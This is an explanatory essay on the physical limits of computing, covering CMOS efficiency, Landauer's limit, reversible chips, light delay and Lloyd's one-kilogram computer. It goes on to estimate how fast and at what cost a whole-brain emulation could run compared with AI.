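Almost all processors use CMOS, a technology that represents ones and zeros by electric charge. A transistor turns its stored energy into heat when it switches, so a chip can run only as fast as its cooling allows. If its power use can't rise, the chip can do more operations per second only by using less energy for each one.

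Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how little energy a CMOS chip could use for one FLOP on 4-bit numbers. Their formula has one term for the transistors and one for the wires between them:

E = nQ + ncLV²

Here n is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the energy lost per switch, c is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the length of wire charged per switch, and V is the voltage. Most of these quantities are uncertain. For example, n could be from 30 to 3,000 and V from 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

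Wires probably use more energy than transistors on today's chips. This limits the energy saved by shrinking transistors, because a wire's capacitance per metre barely changes with its width and has not fallen noticeably since 2007. Thinner wires also have more resistance, which slows signals.

Lowering the voltage from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy used in the wires 49-fold. But at very low voltages a transistor can't switch off properly, so current leaks through it all the time. A leak of ten billionths of an ampere per transistor would waste 520 watts in an H100, which has 80 billion transistors and a total power of 700 watts. Newer transistor designs leak about 50,000 times less, so Ho and colleagues expect leakage to matter little unless the voltage drops too far.

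"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit FLOPs per joule for the maximum efficiency of CMOS processors. If the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, this equals 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit FLOPs per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The typical error is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times. The efficiency of graphics processors has doubled roughly every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

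Chips have moved only a little closer to this limit since 2023. Nvidia lists its Rubin chip at 4 × 10^15 sixteen-bit FLOPs a second, and AgentWiki, a weaker source, puts its power use at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. By these figures, Rubin is 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 and still 130 to 170 times below the estimated limit. With 4-bit numbers, it is 240 to 310 times below the estimated limit.

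Much of the recent progress has come from using shorter numbers. Rubin does almost nine times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Designers can't keep shortening numbers for long, because the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice.

New manufacturing methods are still making chips more energy-efficient. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the version it announced in 2021, and could reach the market in about five years. Improving efficiency 207-fold would take ten gains of that size.

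### The cost of erasing a bit

A different kind of chip could get past the CMOS limit, but it would still be subject to a more basic one. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

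Erasing a bit produces heat because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. If a computer sets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must survive somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, also loses information, because three different pairs of inputs give 0. A NOT gate loses none, because its input can always be worked out from its output.

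Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use this principle to estimate how much better chips could get. Landauer's minimum allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. They round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOPs per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13 FLOPs per joule, which fits Rubin's 8-bit performance. The limit is therefore about three million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

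An ordinary circuit erases far more than ten bits. Ho and colleagues describe a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. An 8-bit multiplier of the same design would need 64 AND gates and 56 adders. Each AND gate produces one bit and each adder produces two, so the 8-bit circuit holds 176 bits, and it overwrites all of them when the next pair of numbers arrives.

Each bit also needs more than the minimum energy, or random heat would keep flipping it. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliability takes 10 to 100 times the minimum. With this allowance and 176 erased bits, the room for improvement shrinks from a factor of three million to between 1,700 and 17,000, before counting the energy used by the wires. A multiplier could get close to ten erased bits only by undoing its intermediate steps instead of overwriting them. The three-million figure therefore assumes that most of the work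 inside each operation is reversible, although it is meant to describe ordinary, non-reversible computing.

Cooling the machine lowers Landauer's minimum in proportion to the temperature, but on Earth this saves no energy overall. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip at −269 °C, where the minimum is about a seventieth of its value at room temperature. However, even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of energy to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, which cancels the advantage, and real refrigerators need more. The bit would still use much less energy than today's memory.

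### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for a computation that erases nothing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done this way. As Works in Progress describes it, the computer works out the answer, copies it, and then runs the whole computation backwards to return to its original state. This leaves the copy of the answer and no intermediate results to erase. The method takes about twice as many steps and needs memory for everything the computer must keep until it runs backwards.

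The circuits need gates that lose no information. One of these, the Toffoli gate, has three inputs. It passes on the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores it to 0.

Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit moves its charge gradually. An ordinary chip drains each transistor abruptly and loses the stored energy, whereas a reversible chip raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns most of the energy to a resonator, which works rather like a pendulum. The more slowly the voltage changes, the less heat the circuit gives off. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the start-up Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts a chip's energy use by a factor of four. Twice as many chips at half the speed would do the same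 work with half the power, and a hundred times as many at a hundredth of the speed would need only 1% of the original power.

Quanta Magazine (2025) calls AI the most promising use of this trade, because so much of its work can run in parallel. But the trade gives up serial speed for parallel capacity, so it would suit a large population of slow minds much better than one fast mind.

Current reversible chips are early prototypes. In May 2025, Vaire said initial tests showed that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations (Kahn 2025). The company then tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's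 adder, which matches the roughly 30% saving, and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors.

Earley told eeNews Europe that the team kept its first chip's logic simple and unoptimised and concentrated on the resonator. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes the company's early chips as a proof of concept, not a commercial product. The chips also don't come close to testing Landauer's limit. According to Ho and colleagues, switching an ordinary gate takes at least 10^−16 joules, about 35,000 times the minimum for erasing a bit, so a 30% saving would still leave energy use far above that minimum. However, Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* predicts that conventional gains will slow soon and says that progress beyond that point would require reversible computing.

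Even a perfect reversible machine would have to erase some bits. Sandberg (1999) gives two reasons in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. Correcting an error erases information, because it turns several possible wrong states into one right state. A machine that observes the outside world also takes in information that it can't return by running backwards, because the world has since changed.

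### Light delay and the size of a machine

No signal travels faster than light, so a larger machine takes longer to act as a whole. Sandberg measures the problem with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and its neurons take about a thousandth of a second per step. A signal therefore crosses the brain in about one step, so S, the crossing time divided by the step time, is about 1. If S is much larger than 1, distant parts of the machine spend many steps waiting for each other.

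The table applies this to three sizes of machine. The last column uses the earlier example of a language model whose chips exchange results 160 times per token. Each exchange is assumed to take as long as light takes to cross the machine once, and nothing else is assumed to take any time.

| Machine | Width | Time for light to cross | Ticks of an H100's clock in that time | Top speed of the language model |
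|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 2.9 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.17 | 65 million tokens a second |
| Building | 100 m | 0.33 microseconds | 610 | 19,000 tokens a second |
| Planet | 12,000 km | 0.04 seconds | 73 million | One token every 6.4 seconds |

Signals inside a chip travel slower than light. The blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* assumes they travel at a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, a signal would take almost two clock cycles to cross an H100 GPU.

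A machine ten times as wide has room for a thousand times as much memory, but signals take ten times as long to cross it. A mind can avoid most of the delay by keeping frequently used data close to its processors and fetching the rest only when necessary. But if every step of its thinking draws on the whole memory, adding memory slows it down.

The speed of light would allow a mind that thinks at human speed to be very large. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so a similar mind could be 30,000 kilometres across before light delay slowed it down. A faster mind would have to be proportionally smaller.

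A machine can grow beyond its limit if its parts work partly on their own. Sandberg compares this to the brain, where quick low-level systems handle most perception and movement, while conscious thought follows more slowly. A planet-sized machine could similarly contain many fast minds that reach joint conclusions slowly. It would be closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to a single very fast thinker.

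Heat limits size too, because a machine's volume grows faster than its surface. If a sphere produces P watts per cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface at temperature T, its largest possible radius is 3σT⁴/P, where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies this to processors that produce 100 watts per cubic centimetre. Even with a surface at 3,600 kelvin, about where ordinary matter melts, the radius can't exceed 29 centimetres. At the same temperature, a machine that produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain could have a radius of two kilometres. Pumped coolant allows larger machines, but the pipes take up space and push the processors further apart.

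Sandberg's design for a planet-sized computer, called Zeus, shows how these limits combine. Zeus is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the size at which diamond would collapse under its own weight. Its processors and memory form an outer layer only 1,350 metres thick. Nearly all the rest is wiring, which takes up about 2,200 times as much space as that layer. Sandberg puts the storage at up to 10^47 bits, but at the density given elsewhere in the paper (5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre), the layer would hold about 7 × 10^45 bits.

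Zeus runs at 4 kelvin, where its surface can radiate only ten gigawatts of heat, which limits it to erasing 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second. At that rate, erasing its whole memory once would take more than 800,000 years. A machine of this size would therefore have to use reversible computing for almost everything, or serve mainly as storage.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd asked how much a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do if only the laws of physics limited it. The Margolus–Levitin theorem sets its maximum speed. A quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A computer can therefore do at most 2E/πħ operations a second. This limit applies to the whole machine, whether it divides its energy among a few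 fast gates or many slow ones.

By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules. Seth Lloyd's "Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation" calculates that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second if it could use all of that energy. Nvidia's Rubin GPU performs 3.5 × 10^16 four-bit floating-point operations a second. Even if each of these counts as several hundred elementary operations, Lloyd's computer would be more than 10^31 times as fast.

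Entropy limits how much information a physical system can store. It measures the number of states the system can be in, and a system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. Lloyd calculates that a kilogram of mass-energy in a volume of one litre can store at most 2.1 × 10^31 bits, about 10^19 times as much as Rubin's 288 gigabytes.

Nobody expects to build this machine. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Someone would have to contain that radiation and control every detail of its state. The machine would also have to get rid of its errors as heat, which Lloyd estimates would require a flow of 4 × 10^26 watts through a one-litre box, about the total output of the sun.

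The machine would be less impressive as a single fast mind. Each bit could flip around ten billion times in the time light would take to cross the machine (about a third of a nanosecond), so almost all its speed would go into parallel work. Gravity may lower the limits further. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that the true maximum is a thousand times lower for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation.

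Lloyd also describes a less extreme version made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit that changed 10^15 times a second, the machine would do 10^40 operations a second. Heat would keep it far below that speed unless its operations were almost perfectly reversible. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a million times the power humanity uses. Its memory looks more achievable, since Lloyd sees no physical reason why one atom could not store one bit. But reading 10^25 bits one after another at 10^12 bits a second would take about 300,000 years.

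### Forethought's totals

Davidson and colleagues, writing for Forethought, add up the room for growth in all three feedback loops. They measure it in effective compute and leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | About 13 |
| Chips | About 2 with present technology, 6 near Landauer's limit |
| Energy on Earth | About 5 |
| All the sun's energy | A further 9 |

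Software and chips together give about 19 orders of magnitude of improvement. Adding all the energy available on Earth brings the total to 24, and adding the rest of the sun's output brings it to 33. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, and some of the figures are much less well supported than others.

The software figure of 13 orders of magnitude is mostly guesswork. It starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOPs. Davidson and colleagues assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, and that each of its computations would be as useful as one in a brain. Software could then improve by five orders of magnitude before it matched human learning, or by three if a system with human abilities needed only 10^27 FLOPs. They added another 4 to 12 to the five because an AI could learn from better data than people do and use better algorithms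 than evolution produced. This gives a range of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The estimate that chips could improve by two orders of magnitude with present technology comes from Ho and colleagues, who state their assumptions and likely error. The estimate of six orders of magnitude near Landauer's limit depends on erasing only ten bits. An ordinary circuit that erased 176 bits and needed the extra energy for reliability could improve by three or four orders of magnitude, and by less once the wires were included. Reversible computing could raise the limit again, but nobody can yet estimate by how much.

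The physics behind the energy figures is more certain, because astronomers know how much light the sun gives off. In early 2025, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by 3,000, which together would increase the energy available to AI 300,000-fold. They are guessing that anyone would build that much solar power or give AI so large a share of the energy.

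Capturing all of the sun's energy would not increase serial speed either. A civilisation would have to surround the sun with collectors and computers, and if these were as far from the sun as the Earth is, Sandberg calculates that a signal between two distant parts would take 11 minutes on average. The last nine orders of magnitude of energy could therefore support an enormous number of separate minds, but could not make any one of them think faster.

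## How fast a brain emulation could run

Signals in a computer can travel up to about three million times as fast as signals in a nerve, so a brain emulation could in principle run much faster than the original brain. How much faster it could run on a real machine depends on what the emulation has to compute, which nobody knows yet.

### From a brain to a program

Making an emulation starts with a scan, which destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope that can show individual synapses. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human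 brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their work, projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain.

A scan shows which neurons connect, but not how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares the scan to the weights of an artificial network, which are useless without the rules for running them. Researchers have to learn these rules from living tissue, then infer each neuron's properties from microscope images. In mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Checking a whole model is harder, because nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The summary concludes that this lack of data limits emulation more than hardware or algorithms do. The Allen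 Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away.

Once the model exists, a computer advances it in small steps of time. In one of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI,

where I is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the cell's membrane, V₀ is its resting voltage, and τ is the time it takes for most of a disturbance to leak away. When V passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and V resets. This takes between 4 and 40 FLOPs per neuron for each millisecond of brain time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also tracks the ion channels that produce the spike, and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Researchers can add further detail by dividing each neuron into compartments with their own voltages, which multiplies the cost again.

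### What each level of detail requires

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much memory and arithmetic an emulation would need at each of their levels of detail. The table gives the three levels that most experts at their workshop thought might be enough. The chip counts are for Nvidia's Rubin, which has 288 gigabytes of memory and performs 4 × 10^15 sixteen-bit FLOPs a second.

| Level | Memory | FLOPs per second, at the speed of life | Chips to hold it | Chips to do the arithmetic |
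|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 8,000 terabytes | 10^18 | 28,000 | 250 |
| Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10,000 terabytes | 10^22 | 35,000 | 2.5 million |
| The same, plus the chemistry inside | 1 million terabytes | 10^25 | 3.5 million | 2.5 billion |

The estimate for a spiking network may be ten times too low, since its listed inputs multiply to 10^19. Even at the higher figure, a machine large enough to hold the network could do the arithmetic about ten times faster than real time. At the next level of detail, arithmetic becomes the limit, and running the emulation in real time would take roughly two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity at the start of 2026.

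Sandberg and Bostrom's more optimistic forecast was that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOPs a second by 2019. Their cautious forecast, based on ordinary computers, was 2042. The supercomputer El Capitan reached about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOPs a second in 2024, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million.

In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) work out two cases with relatively little detail. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other gives each neuron five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. In the web edition, they estimate that a human-scale emulation needs one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and about 10^19 FLOPs a second. That would take 3,500 to 10,400 Rubin chips for the memory and 2,500 for the arithmetic.

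This is a thousandth of the 10^22 in the table, largely because the 2008 estimate assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron, where this one assumes five. The web edition also puts a mouse brain at 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOPs a second, at least 50 times the figure in the original report, so these estimates are unsettled.

Both of the 2025 cases leave out the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so an emulation built to either specification could not form new memories. Both cases also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave.

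An event-driven program can reduce the arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. A program that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds does 10,000 updates per synapse for each second of brain time. If the neurons fire once a second on average, an event-driven program does one. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce the total computation by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller in networks that fire often, and Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because their state changes continuously.

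### What researchers have simulated so far

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm, a model that connects a simulated body and surroundings to a detailed copy of the worm's circuit for sensing and moving. The simulated worm's movements change what it senses next, as a real worm's do.

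The fruit fly is the largest animal whose whole brain has been modeled from a real wiring diagram. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map of one fly's brain to build a network of roughly 100,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synapses. The model correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. In 2025, a team led by Sandia National Laboratories put the fly's wiring on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which handle spikes as events, and ran it orders of magnitude faster than conventional software had.

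In March 2026, Eon Systems, a start-up in which Shiu holds shares, connected the fly model to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed. Separate controllers turned the activity of a few output neurons into leg movements, so the fly's lifelike walking is weak evidence that the brain model is accurate.

Larger simulations have run slower than life:

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Times slower than life |
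|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse-sized network on IBM's Blue Gene (2007) | 8 million | 50 billion | Simple spiking neurons | 10 |
| Cortical network on Japan's K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Simple spiking neurons | About 2,500 |
| Human-scale network on 14,012 GPUs (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple spiking neurons | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Up to 32 |

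The Blue Gene figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom, and the K computer figures come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). The human-scale network's speed depended on how often its neurons fired.

The mouse cortex model is the most detailed of these. It covers 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), whose researchers led the work with the Allen Institute. It still lacks learning, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. The Allen Institute's Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. Arkhipov thinks a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same machine.

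The slowdowns in the table are a poor guide to what hardware could achieve. As Sandberg and Bostrom point out, researchers usually choose the largest model that fits on their machine and simulate a few seconds of activity, so a slow run is good enough.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) simulates the largest network discussed here, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 11.2 million processor cores of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. It sustains 2.4 × 10^16 FLOPs a second, only about 1% of the peak speed of the machines it uses. The processors spend much of their time fetching scattered synapses from memory and do little arithmetic with each one. Spikes also travel between processors in messages that average 357 bytes, but the links between processors need messages of several thousand bytes to reach full speed.

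### A network of the right size is not a copied brain

None of the human-scale networks copies a person's synapses. Feng and colleagues started from brain scans that divide the cortex into 18,432 blocks of about 870,000 neurons each. They used the scans to set how strongly the blocks connect to one another, and a random procedure to connect individual neurons within and between blocks. The network may produce realistic rhythms of activity, but it cannot contain anyone's memories. Futurism describes a similar plan to simulate 20 billion neurons, as many as in the human cortex, on the German supercomputer JUPITER.

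Random wiring also allows a shortcut that an emulation could not use. The program can save the rule for generating a synapse and recreate the same synapse whenever a spike has to cross it, rather than keeping the synapse in memory. In a test on part of the network, Feng and colleagues used this method, along with a more compact index, to cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich used the same idea to simulate 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, although one second of activity took 50 days. No short rule can generate a person's synapses, and they change as the person learns, so an emulation has to store them.

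The fly model comes much closer to copying a particular brain, because its connections come from a real fly. But it gives all its neurons the same basic electrical properties, has no way to learn, and doesn't copy the state of the living fly's brain.

### Circuits that run faster than life

Simulations of small brain networks already run faster than real time. One common test is a model of the cortex beneath a square millimetre of the brain's surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. IBM's experimental INC-3000 computer ran it at about four times biological speed. In 2023, a German team reached about 20 times biological speed with 35 FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits). Small models have a speed advantage because their synapse data can be stored close to the processors and their spikes cross only a few chips.

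Zanichelli and colleagues list Intel's Hala Point as having 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and Intel says it can run a network of that size 20 times as fast as a human brain. However, it has only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with more than a thousand in a human brain.

The BrainScaleS chips from Heidelberg University are faster still, because each neuron is an electronic circuit whose voltage follows the equation given earlier, so the chip doesn't have to calculate it step by step. The time τ equals the circuit's capacitance divided by its conductance, so engineers can shorten it by using a small capacitor. If τ is 10 milliseconds in a living cell and 10 microseconds in the circuit, the circuit runs 1,000 times as fast as the cell. The current BrainScaleS-2 chips run at about this speed, and the first generation ran about 10,000 times as fast as living cells.

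BrainScaleS-2's thousandfold speedup would be hard to extend to a whole brain. Each chip has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses, so 10^14 synapses would need some 760 million chips. A signal that takes a millisecond to arrive in the brain would have to travel between chips in a microsecond. Small manufacturing variations also make the circuits differ slightly. Engineers can correct much of this by calibration, but an emulation would need millions of neurons to match particular originals.

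### A worked example

An emulation that stores 10^14 synapses at four bytes each would need 400 terabytes, enough to fill about 2,100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece. If each chip reads 8 terabytes a second, it can read its whole memory in 24 milliseconds. If the average neuron fires once a second and the program reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, one second of brain time requires reading each synapse about once. The emulation could therefore run about 40 times as fast as a biological brain.

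More generally, memory bandwidth limits the speed-up factor to

nB / (Sbr),

where n is the number of chips, B is the bandwidth of each, S is the number of synapses, b is the number of bytes per synapse, and r is the average number of spikes per neuron per second. If the neurons fired seven times a second, the limit would fall from 40 to about 6. A brain with ten times as many synapses would need ten times as many chips to hold it, but would run at the same speed.

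The speed-up limit of 40 does not count the data for the neurons themselves. If the program reads and rewrites eight bytes for each of 86 billion neurons every millisecond of brain time, it moves another 1,400 terabytes per second of brain time, and the speed-up falls to about 9. Keeping this data in the chips' small internal memories would avoid most of that loss. An emulation that learns would move more data still, because it would also have to rewrite the synapses it changes.

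An operator can run the emulation faster by spreading the synapses across more chips. With 50,000 chips, each would hold only 8 gigabytes of synapses, and the limit would rise to 1,000. Chips that keep all their memory on the processor could be faster still. A Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes and can read all of it in about two microseconds, so about 9,100 wafers could hold the synapses and read each one more than 400,000 times a second. Memory bandwidth would then no longer be the main problem.

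The chips must also exchange spikes. Neighbouring neurons can affect each other within a fraction of a millisecond, so simulators typically exchange signals every 0.1 to 1 millisecond of brain time. At a speed-up of 1,000, that leaves 0.1 to 1 microsecond of real time between exchanges. Feng and colleagues report that a signal on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop. If every exchange had to wait for one hop, the emulation could run at most about 930 times as fast as a biological brain with exchanges every millisecond, or 93 times as fast with exchanges every 0.1 milliseconds.

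The brain's own signal delays make communication between processors easier. In the LineShine simulation, spikes sent between processors had an average of 76 time steps to reach their targets, although some had only one. The program sends the urgent spikes first and the others while the processors compute. An emulation could do the same and keep closely connected neurons on the same chip. A 1,000-fold speed-up therefore looks difficult but not impossible for a spiking network.

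A speed-up of a million would shrink the time between exchanges to between 0.1 and 1 nanosecond. Light travels only 3 to 30 centimetres in that time, so the whole machine would have to be about that size. On the earlier assumptions, it would also need 50 million chips, which would draw 50 gigawatts at a kilowatt each. No known way of packing or cooling chips comes close to fitting that into so small a space.

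More biological detail would lower all these speeds. If the program had to update every stored number every 0.1 milliseconds instead of waiting for spikes, it would go through its memory 10,000 times for each second of brain time. Each pass takes 24 milliseconds, so emulating one second would take four minutes, 240 times slower than real time. With three petabytes to store, the emulation would need about 15,600 of the 192-gigabyte chips to run at that speed and 3.75 million to run in real time.

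### What speed would cost

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". A brain does most of its work in parallel, so doubling an emulation's speed should take about twice as much hardware. Hanson therefore expects the cost per clock hour to rise roughly in proportion to speed over a very wide range, so an hour of experienced time would cost about the same at any speed in that range.

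Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to stop being proportional to its speed at very low and very high speeds. A very slow emulation still needs storage for its whole brain, so slowing it further saves little money. At very high speeds, signal delays make each further gain in speed cost more than the last. Hanson suggests that costs might stay proportional up to about a million times human speed, and that a typical emulation might run at about a thousand times human speed.

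The costs in the worked example follow the same pattern. The table counts only memory bandwidth and is based on an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per chip.

| Speed-up factor | Chips | Cost per hour of clock time | Cost per hour of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | $8,300 | $8,300 |
| 40 | 2,100 | $8,300 | $200 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | $200,000 | $200 |

Running this emulation at human speed would waste almost all of the bandwidth its owner paid for. It would be better to keep most of a slow emulation's synapses in cheaper, slower memory. Delays between today's machines would probably raise the cost per hour of thinking beyond about 1,000 times human speed, well below the million times that Hanson suggests.

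Language models cost less per token at low speeds because each read of the weights from memory can serve many users. Two emulations can't share their synapses this way once they have learned different things. Running an emulation slowly alongside others therefore doesn't lower its cost per subjective second, but within Hanson's range, running it faster doesn't raise that cost either.

### A body and surroundings that keep up

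An emulation also needs an environment to sense and act on that runs at a matching speed. If an emulation ran 1,000 times as fast as a biological brain and watched an ordinary video at 30 frames per second, it would experience about 33 seconds between frames.

Simulated surroundings can be sped up along with the emulation, and they take far less computation than the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that convincing sights, sounds and other sensations would take several hundred trillion FLOPs a second in real time, most of it for vision. A full simulation of the muscles would take about another hundred trillion. These figures scale with the emulation's speed, so at 1,000 times real time the body and surroundings together would need about 10^18 FLOPs a second. That is a few hundred Rubin chips, compared with 50,000 for the brain in the example. Here too, speed may be a bigger problem than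 the amount of computation. A realistic sense of touch needs about a thousand updates a second in real time, and so about a million a second at 1,000 times that speed.

The simulation could also be much simpler than reality. Sandberg and Bostrom think that ordinary game software might be enough for testing an emulation, though a person who had to live there would probably find it confining. New emulations might also need time to learn to use unfamiliar bodies, because people's motor skills are tuned to the limbs they grew up with.

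A robot body in the real world is harder to speed up. Hanson notes that the time a limb naturally takes to swing is proportional to its length, and that animals' reaction times roughly scale with body size. An emulation that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person would therefore be best suited to a body about 1,000 times shorter than a human one, or less than two millimetres tall. In a full-sized robot, it would wait several minutes of its own time for an arm movement that takes a third of a second.

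## Whether an emulation could match an AI's self-improvement

A person copied into a computer would be running software, just as an AI is, so the copy might seem able to improve in all the same ways. This argument for parity has four premises:

1. A mind that runs on a computer gains from better computers.
2. An emulated brain can make use of added memory.
3. An emulation can improve its own workings as well as an AI can.
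4. Emulations will arrive in time to compete with AI, at a comparable running cost.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, comes close to this argument. He thinks people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. They could replace the brain part by part, or scan it and enhance the copy. On this view, leaving biology behind may not be enough to keep up, because the copy still needs to be enhanced.

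In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene expects that where intelligence comes to dominate the universe, beings that can adapt their abilities and needs to many environments will hold most of the territory. Human minds evolved to spread genes on one planet, so he wants people to become substrate-independent, and he considers emulation the most conservative way to do it. An emulation gives full access to the operations underlying a mind, which would let people try gradual, tentative changes. Koene hopes for a balance among many minds of similar power, like the balance among people today.

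Koene also suggests that emulations may be hard to improve, because human intelligence may depend on such a fine balance that most modifications would endanger survival. He suspects that AI has a similar weakness, since a mind that can rewrite its own rewards may lose every reason to act. He concludes that a truly general superintelligence may be impossible. If so, emulations would match AI partly because AI is limited too. The AI systems of 2026 aren't a test of his idea about rewards, because their developers still choose them.

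### Unequal gains from better computers

Faster chips would speed up an emulation, but chip companies design their products for AI. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second in its tensor cores, circuits that multiply tables of numbers. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a brain simulation can't use these circuits, which leaves it with 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP per second, about a fifteenth as much. A new chip with twice as many tensor cores would double the arithmetic available to an AI but would not speed up an emulation. More memory and bandwidth would help both.

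The essay estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100s and could run at up to five times human speed. Each chip would simulate 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to advance them by a tenth of a millisecond, but running at ten times human speed would allow only 10 microseconds for that step. Adding chips would raise the maximum speed by giving each chip less work, until network delays became the limit at around 100 times human speed.

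AI designers can also reshape a model to suit a new chip, for instance by giving it fewer layers, but an emulation has to keep the wiring of the brain it copies.

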